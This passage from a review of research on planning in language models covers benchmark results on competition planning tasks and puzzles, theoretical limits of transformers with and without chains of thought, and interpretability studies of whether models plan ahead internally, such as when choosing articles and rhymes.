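| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 3 |
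| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 2 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** | **20** |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161, and DeepSeek-R1 157, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much. It solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, and since random names can hardly help, chance must shift the results by a few tasks per domain. The lead also depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats. On the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu is ahead by 181 tasks to 156. A rule like "pick up every spanner on the way to the gate" solves Spanner, and a model that finds such a rule can skip the search that a general-purpose planner has to perform. Still, Gemini matched competition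 winners on new tasks without using tools, which is a large improvement on the failures of 2023.

The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is much too large to be due to chance. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the prompt told it to provide only the plan, so its 20 successes are close to direct answers. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement is probably due to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. That seems likely, but the models also differ in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra text it leads GPT-5 to write before answering. Running one model with and without that extra text would be a cleaner test.

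After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. GPT-4.1, which had solved 20, solved none. The weaker models evidently relied heavily on the words' meanings. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, so it may have remembered something useful about them. If recognition explained its success, its total should have fallen much more in the other four domains, which it never recognised, but it fell by seven tasks in each group.

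Several of the plans ran to more than 200 steps. The longest, by GPT-5, had 1,729 steps and was for operating a lift. Length again overstates the difficulty, since a lift can fetch and deliver passengers one after another. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took the shortcut of first putting every block on the table. Such plans count because the test accepts any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and conventional planners are still decisively better at it. A language model does not guarantee that its plan is the shortest or even that it works, so a user needed VAL to tell which plans were valid.

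The models also need far more computing power than conventional planners, which run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. There is little practical reason to use a language model for a task already written in PDDL.

### Small puzzles that still cause trouble

Monti and colleagues tested language models on Sokoban puzzles reduced to a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B became steadily less accurate once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

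The preprint describes this as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", which is hard to accept because the task involves no choices. A model only has to count the squares in a row of near-identical characters and write the same letter that many times, and Monti and colleagues themselves consider counting errors the main cause. GPT-5-mini often got the distance wrong even when it only had to describe the corridor to a planning program. The abstract of the published *SokoBench* now refers to errors that accumulate and can't be undone. The competition tasks don't require a model to count characters, because PDDL gives every location its own name. DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 of the 45 Sokoban tasks among them.

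Language models often fail to solve the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid, even though no position is more than 31 moves from the goal. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 random positions to four models. GPT-5-Thinking did best but solved only 30%, even with a prompt that demonstrated a search method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle. Many attempts included illegal moves. GPT-5-Thinking then got up to three more tries at each puzzle it had failed, each with a description of its last error and the length of the shortest solution. This raised its total to 68%. On average, the puzzles it solved this way took 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

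Schepanowski and Ling also ran a test that prevented illegal moves. They listed the legal moves, let the model choose one, updated the board and asked again. No model solved any puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. They take this as evidence of weak planning, but the set-up may have contributed to the failures. Each request showed the current board and the previous move but apparently no earlier boards, so the model could avoid undoing its last move but had no record of other positions it had visited. It also had to plan from scratch at every move.

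GPT-5 was also tested on the competition tasks and solved more than half of them. The difference is probably due to the kind of problem. Once a lift has dropped off a passenger, the plan doesn't need to move that passenger again, but in the 8-puzzle, placing the later tiles usually means moving the ones already in place.

### Judging an action and judging what is reachable

ACPBench Hard, by Kokel and colleagues, tests planning with 1,040 questions from 13 domains. It has eight kinds of question, such as what an action changes, which actions are possible now, and which action can never become possible. Models must write the answer themselves rather than pick it from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly described the effects of an action 89% of the time. It gave a complete and correct list of the currently possible actions 44% of the time, and named an action that can never become possible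 (or correctly said there was none) 12% of the time.

Kokel and colleagues tested fifteen models, the newest of which was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, so the results predate the models that did well on the competition tasks. They also cut off every response at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT-OSS, which makes the scores for reasoning models less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 on six of the eight kinds of question, perhaps because it often reached the limit before giving an answer.

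Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put the same questions to newer open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether some questions are simply harder or whether they require a different ability. Their method comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and predicts the chance of a correct answer as *σ*(*θ* − *b*), where *σ* converts any number into a probability. The version that struck the best balance between fit and simplicity uses two abilities and multiplies the results:

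*P* = *σ*(*θ*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × *σ*(*θ*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance of success on one and a 10% chance on the other answers correctly 9% of the time.

Huang and colleagues interpret *θ*<sub>1</sub> as judging single actions and their immediate effects, and *θ*<sub>2</sub> as judging what can be reached at all. Larger models and models with thinking on were better at judging single actions. Size and thinking did little for judging reachability, and a harness in which the model kept notes on the positions it had explored did not help either. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible step in a faulty plan 93% of the time, but it could name an action that never becomes possible only 7% of the time. When the researchers gave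 it a complete list of what was reachable, which it couldn't reliably produce itself, its accuracy on questions about unreachable facts rose from 57% to 70%.

The evidence for two separate abilities is reasonable but not overwhelming. Including the second ability raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Listing the currently possible actions, which concerns only the present state, also scored as harder on the "reachability" scale than some actual reachability questions, so *θ*<sub>2</sub> may partly measure the ability to list things exhaustively.

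Neither study included GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the low scores do not contradict the competition results. Even a single model could produce good plans and still answer questions about reachability poorly. A valid plan needs only one route to the goal, whereas showing that something can never happen means ruling out every route. In Blocksworld a planner rarely has to do that, because the hand can undo any move. In Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there, so a good player has to see in advance which positions are unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer Sokoban tasks than Scorpion Maidu (15 to 22), but it solved more Floortile tasks (25 to 21), although Floortile robots can also trap themselves by painting the tiles around them.

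## What can a model compute without writing out its steps?

The fixed number of layers in each forward pass gives a mathematical reason to expect written steps to help a model with tasks such as planning. But some failures without written steps occur because the model has not learned to solve the problem in a single forward pass, even though one pass could be enough in principle.

### Depth and width

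Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its input. In each layer, attention lets each position draw on the vectors of earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each position's vector separately. The model can process all positions in a layer at the same time, but it has to run the layers in order because each one uses the results of the one before. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers. In one pass it can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a chain of calculations that depend on one another can run through at most 64 layers, however long the prompt is.

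Researchers make this limit precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The comparison uses four classes of problems, all solvable by circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*.

| Class | Problems it contains |
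|---|---|
| AC<sup>0</sup> | Solvable at a fixed depth with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs |
| TC<sup>0</sup> | The same, but also allowing majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC<sup>1</sup> | Solvable with gates that take at most two inputs, at a depth that grows with the logarithm of *n* |
| P | Solvable by an ordinary algorithm in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

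Each class contains the ones above it. TC<sup>0</sup> is strictly larger than AC<sup>0</sup> because its circuits can use majority gates, which AC<sup>0</sup> circuits can't simulate. Most complexity theorists expect the other classes to differ too, but no one has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals P as an open question.

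### What written steps add

Earlier work showed that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that when the model can write tokens before answering, the limit depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
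|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can decide, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if the number is quadratic | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The polynomial case is much more general. Merrill and Sabharwal show that by writing *t* tokens, a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there.

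In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result with circuits. Suppose a circuit inverts bit *a* and then takes the AND of the result with bit *b*. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the transformer first writes 1, the inverse of *a*. It then reads that 1 with *b* and writes 1 for the AND. A transformer can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates this way in *T* tokens, however deep the circuit is, because each result it writes becomes an input at depth zero for later gates.

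Their proof also explains why a few tokens add so little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can evaluate them all at once and pick the one the model would have written, so it gets the same answer without the extra depth. With 1,000 such tokens there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible texts, which is too many for this shortcut to work.

These theorems describe idealised transformers. The TC<sup>0</sup> limit assumes that the number of bits in each internal number grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a position or a count. Li and colleagues prove that the limit tightens to AC<sup>0</sup> if the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, so the tighter limit applies to them on long enough inputs. It may matter little at ordinary lengths, since 12 bits are enough to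 number 4,096 positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume that attention is divided equally among the best-matching positions, that a position can't attend to itself, and that the network can select part of a vector before rescaling it. Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every length. Some of these assumptions may not be essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind in common use, can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens they can write.

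The positive results show only that the right weights exist, not that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be too many to run, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves consider running that many likely to be intractable with a large model.

The negative results also usually rest on unproved assumptions. Proving that a model can't solve a particular problem by answering directly requires showing that the problem lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, which usually means assuming something like TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup>. It does not require the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of that hypothesis in October 2026. The refutations don't affect the differences between the classes in the table above, which all lie within P. Hardness results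 that did assume the hypothesis have lost their support, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that they may still be true.

### Five objects in a row

For example, a model might be given five objects in the order ABCDE and two instructions, "swap the first two" and "move the first to the end". Following them in that order gives BACDE and then ACDEB. Following them in the opposite order gives BCDEA and then CBDEA. Because the order matters, the model has to combine the instructions in sequence and can't just count how often each one occurs.

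This task is easy with written steps. The model writes the arrangement after each instruction, and each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next instruction. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state machine can track them, and a number of tokens proportional to the number of instructions is enough.

Without written steps, no fixed-depth transformer can track rearrangements of five objects on inputs of every length, provided that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>. David Barrington proved in 1986 that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> into a sequence of such rearrangements. If TC<sup>0</sup> circuits could track them, they could solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be the same. The argument needs at least five objects; with four, the task is in TC<sup>0</sup>.

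Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task from scratch. The models solved it well with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether the chain of thought helped only by giving the models more to learn from during training, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements at each position without letting them read their own predictions back. These models had the same information but did worse, which suggests that the benefit came from feeding results back. The same held for repeatedly squaring a number (and keeping the remainder after division by a prime) and for evaluating a circuit gate by gate, two other tasks that seem to need serial steps.

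The theorem only rules out one fixed depth working for sequences of every length, so a particular model may still have enough layers for long ones. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so combining 1,000 of them takes only ten rounds. If each round took a few layers, a 64-layer model would have enough depth. Experiments are needed to find at what sequence length a large model runs out of layers.

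A model that has written nine actions of a Blocksworld plan without taking notes has to work out where every block is before it can choose the tenth. The text contains only the actions, so the model must compute the resulting arrangement within the layers it has.

### Parity

Parity looks like a simpler version of the same task. In an example from *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the task is to decide whether the digit 2 appears an even or odd number of times in 91223822122515222430601862928242722242251. It appears 18 times, so the answer is "even".

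A person would probably go through the digits one at a time, but the task doesn't require that. The order of the digits is irrelevant, so a transformer can look at them all at once. Attention spread evenly over the 41 digits gives the share that are 2s, and multiplying by 41 gives the count. It then only has to determine whether 18 is even. Parity is therefore in TC<sup>0</sup>, and a transformer of fixed depth can compute it if its internal numbers have enough bits for the count. (It is not in AC<sup>0</sup>, so a model with a fixed number of bits must fail on long enough inputs.)

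This method is probably hard to learn gradually. Turning any one digit into a 2 flips the answer but changes the average by only 1/41. A model that misses a single 2 gets the answer wrong, so a nearly correct method earns no credit during training.

Experiments with small models suggest that much depends on training. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough for parity, but *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reports that two-layer models had difficulty learning it without extra blank tokens. Both results are consistent with the theory, which shows only that a solution exists.

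Adding up a long list of whole numbers is also in TC<sup>0</sup>, but in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models answering directly could handle only a few words per turn. A failure like this shows that a model has not learned a parallel method, but it does not rule out that one exists.

### Direct answers from Qwen3

Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 12 tasks with thinking on and off. This isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, because each model's weights stay the same. Every answer was a single word, letter or digit, so accuracy with thinking off approximates what the model can do in a single forward pass. The table shows the percentage correct on nine of the tasks.

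| Task | Chance | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 49.6 | 76.5 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| Cycle | 50 | 45.4 | 92.8 | 45.4 | 96.6 |
| Subsum | 10 | 0.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 | 94.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 20 | 28.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 97.9 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 20 | 3.3 | 76.8 | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 16.7 | 43.8 | 87.9 | 50.6 | 90.2 |
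| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 20 | 35.0 | 55.5 | 42.6 | 63.8 |

The parity problems had between 5 and 100 digits. In the cycle task, the model gets a shuffled list of arrows that connect points in either one big loop or two smaller ones, and has to say whether two given points are on the same loop. In subsum, it has to find the largest total it can make from a list of numbers without using two adjacent numbers, and report that total's last digit.

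Qwen3 seems unlikely to have written out its steps much here, although it tends to do so even with thinking off, which could spoil the comparison. The sample prompts ask for only the answer, and Qwen3-8B's 28% on school word problems is far below its score when it writes out its steps.

Thinking made little difference on common-sense questions, which mostly require recall, but it made a very large difference on tasks with several dependent steps. The larger model did better on some of these tasks even without thinking. It got 49% of school word problems right, compared with 28% for the smaller model, so it evidently does more of the arithmetic internally. On parity, neither model did better than chance.

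Some scores are too low to be random guesses. Qwen3-8B got 0.6% on subsum, where random digits would score 10%. It may have given the first digit of the total or answered in the wrong format. Both models scored exactly 45.4% on the cycle task, as they would if they always gave the same answer. Scores like these show that the models failed, but are a poor guide to how close they came.

On problems of this size, the near-chance scores on parity and cycle are better evidence of what Qwen3 learned than of what a transformer can compute. Xu and colleagues go too far in saying that the scores corroborate the theoretical limits of transformers. Parity is within TC<sup>0</sup>, and seven bits are enough to count up to 100 digits. The cycle task is probably outside TC<sup>0</sup>, but 64 layers should be enough to follow 100 arrows. A transformer could compute where one step leads from every point,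 then two steps, then four, and seven rounds of doubling would cover the whole loop.

Writing the steps down doesn't guarantee success either. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B still got about one parity problem in five wrong, although a written chain of thought is more than enough for counting digits one by one. Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all 12 tasks. Parity was the slowest task to learn, but the model reached 98.3% on it with chains of thought averaging 1,699 characters, about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's average of 6,390.

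### Filler tokens

Writing dots before answering did not help the models that Wei and colleagues prompted, but those models had not been trained to do so. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers trained to use such filler tokens reached perfect accuracy on certain tasks, while models that answered immediately did poorly.

The dots carry no information, but each one adds a position to the input. The network computes a new vector at that position in every layer, and later positions can use those vectors through attention. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. There are 161,700 groups of three, and extra positions give the network room to check more of them in parallel.

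The dots can't return a result to the bottom layer, because the next token will be a dot whatever the network has computed. The longest chain of dependent calculations therefore stays the same. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* concludes that even a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC<sup>0</sup>. The extra tokens probably let it solve more of the problems in that class, such as questions that combine many layers of "there is" and "for every".

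The *Pause Tokens* paper shows that transformers with internal numbers of a fixed size can solve all of AC<sup>0</sup> if they may use polynomially many blank tokens, and strictly less without them. If the size of the numbers grows logarithmically, transformers with blank tokens can solve all of TC<sup>0</sup>. Blank tokens may help with parity because each position can use information only from the sequence up to that point. Blank tokens after the last digit add positions that can use the whole sequence.

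### Reasoning in hidden states

Each step in a chain of thought passes very little information to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind that choice in Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers. Some researchers therefore have models do intermediate computation without producing tokens. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Some models extend the sequence with internal vectors instead of words, so computation builds up from position to position as it does in a chain of thought. Looped models run the same layers several times before producing a token.

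Both kinds of model can reason through many serial steps without writing anything. If a looped model runs a block of *L* layers *r* times, a chain of dependent calculations can pass through *r* × *L* layers before the next token appears. So a direct answer from such a model is not evidence that it took few steps to compute.

However, a looped model that always runs its block 50 times still has a fixed depth, so the theoretical limit still applies. To remove the limit, the number of loops has to grow with the length of the input, though it may not have to grow fast. Rearrangements of five objects can be combined in pairs, so doubling the length of the sequence adds only one round.

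The best-known recent example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens in 2025. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it improves on reasoning benchmarks when run for up to 50 loops, at which point it uses about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Its training needed no special reasoning examples. But each loop has to wait for the one before it, so 50 loops take 50 times as long as one. Standard software also stores attention data separately for every layer and every loop, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of loops. A chain of thought is slow too, but a model can stop writing one when it has its answer, whereas a fixed number of loops runs for every token, easy or hard.

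*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics* describes the gains from extra loops at test time as unreliable and attributes this to a poor understanding of how the internal vectors change from loop to loop.

Comparing looped models with ordinary ones of the same size can also unfairly favor the looped models, because looping increases the computation used in each training step. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that the comparison should hold training computation equal. When it does, using that computation for more parameters instead of more loops can produce the better model. The paper proposes a training recipe intended to close that gap.

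## Do models plan internally before they write?

A forward pass only has to produce the next token, but it can also compute information that helps with later ones. For example, a model can represent the end of a sentence in advance and use it to select the words that lead there. Researchers have found this kind of planning from one word to a line of verse ahead, though not in every model. They have found much less evidence of it across a whole chain of thought, and their experiments do not cover long tasks with tools.

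### Why decoding a word does not prove a plan

Researchers usually look for a plan by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict something the model will write later from its activations (the vectors inside the network). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the later text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. A model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan, yet a probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead. Activations can also contain information that has no effect on the output. For example, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that models keep information about correct continuations that they don't write.

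Hanna and Ameisen tested how misleading a probe can be. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen its animal there, the other animal should have appeared, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote of a "small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals.

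They therefore define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that

1. causes the model to write that word or concept later on, beyond the next token (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin by the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That meets the first condition. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not shape the text in between, and the second condition is not met.

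### "An" before "accountant"

English articles provide a simple test of both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, about 23% of which require "an", and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. (They also tested the 32-billion version, but only on its outputs.)

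Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The share of "an" cases that a model got right rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% at 14B. Not knowing the answer doesn't explain the small models' failures, because in a similar task about dogs leaving a group, they gave the right number but used the wrong verb, writing "there are 1 dog".

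Hanna and Ameisen examined the models' internal computation using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a large set of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article. They raised the probability of "an" by activating other features that promote it.

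Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly written it. Amplifying them to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly written "a". Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default and need the noun only to write "an" instead. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

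Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature pushes directly towards "an", which could happen if the model represents the two words in similar ways. They held all the other features fixed, so that the noun's features could act only directly. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the noun's features hurt as often as it helped. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog". This evidence makes a good case for planning, though only one word ahead. The ability is also inconsistent. When the 4B and 8B models failed, they had far fewer of these features active than when they succeeded. In Spanish, no model chose the article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the features had little effect.

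Results on short programs are similar. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied similar criteria to Gemma-2-2B on 60 simple Python problems that its instruction-tuned version had solved. They found planning on 13 and improvisation on 11, and did not classify the other 36 as either. One problem asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The model starts its code with `digits` because it is about to call `sort`. When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", it started with `max_num =` instead and wrote a program that failed the tests. The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, also planned, but towards "max", and made the same mistake without any features being suppressed.

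Some of their cases are less convincing. In one, the program needs the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 for the tetrahedral numbers. The earliest feature counted as planning the 2 is active at the word "find" in the instructions, apparently before the model has read which number it should find. If so, the feature can't be a plan for this formula at that point, even though suppressing it makes the program fail.

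### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme allows a test of planning over a longer distance, because the first line of a couplet limits how the second can end but leaves the words in between mostly open. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected to show that the model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

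When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". When the researchers added the concept "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. These results meet both conditions. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

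However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed the plan in the other poems. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Other models can produce a good rhyme without planning it. Given the same first line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues found no features that met their criteria for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

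Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on 985 first lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme. It seemed to write most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line directed its attention back to the first line, which supplied the rhyme sound. When the researchers swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another sound, the 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each altered line and had the model fill it in with the new rhyme features still active. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line, so the words leading up to the rhyme had apparently not adapted to it.

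Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report more positive results from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They took the average activations for first lines ending in one sound, subtracted those for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that end like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before the rhyme had also adapted to the new sound, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill the gap. All the models chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance, and altered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the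 original one.

The difference between the two tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide any effect of the rest of the line. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the rest of the line could indicate the new rhyme. But the model may adapt just a few words. In one of their examples, it replaces "every trick" with "sun and rain" and keeps the first half of the line as it was. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active shortly before a phrase like "in the night". When they amplified such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the context to it, even with the 14B model.

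### Where the rhyme is stored

Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is an ambiguous test. It may have the same effect as replacing that word, which would change the rhyme even if the model planned nothing. Changing the activations at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own. If this changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to the line break and used it later.

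In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes on the first word of the new line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

They then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they took activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", inserted them at the same position in a prompt ending in "fright", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed to match when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

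| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. Around its 30th layer, influence on the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads (separate units that each draw on earlier tokens) transfer most of it. The other models used the rhyme word itself while writing, although most of the larger ones had the same information at the line break. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues likewise found that changes at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

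Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for these figures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too wide to be sampling error. They also counted only the final rhyme, so their experiment tests forward planning but not whether the stored rhyme shapes the words before it.

### Does a chain of thought follow a plan?

A model that writes a long chain of thought might already have worked out the answer and be filling in the steps. To test this, Xu and colleagues probed the activations along each chain of thought in their 12 tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small network trained separately for each layer. It transforms the activations at one token so that the model's output layer can turn them into a prediction. Separate versions predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

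On parity, the even-or-odd counting task, the probe could not predict the answer until the model had finished counting. In Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.94 right after the last digit. In the task with one big loop or two smaller ones, the probe likewise could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

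The timing makes sense if the model works through these problems step by step. In the earlier parity example, 18 of the 41 digits are 2s, so with one digit left, a model that doesn't look ahead could get the final answer from its running count only 56% of the time. The models also did no better than chance on these tasks when answering directly, so they probably had no answer early on for the probe to find.

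On easier, common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of the chain of thought. But its predictions were less accurate than the model's own direct answers, and Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a vague gist rather than the result of planned reasoning. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe's confidence was high, the model skipped 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across the 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

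The probes for upcoming text could not predict far ahead either. In the smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained on these tasks, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy lasted for more tokens on parity and the loop task, but reasoning on those tasks follows a fixed pattern, like the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning well on parity, where longer inputs take longer to count, but badly on the loop task, where the length depends on a path the model has not yet traced.

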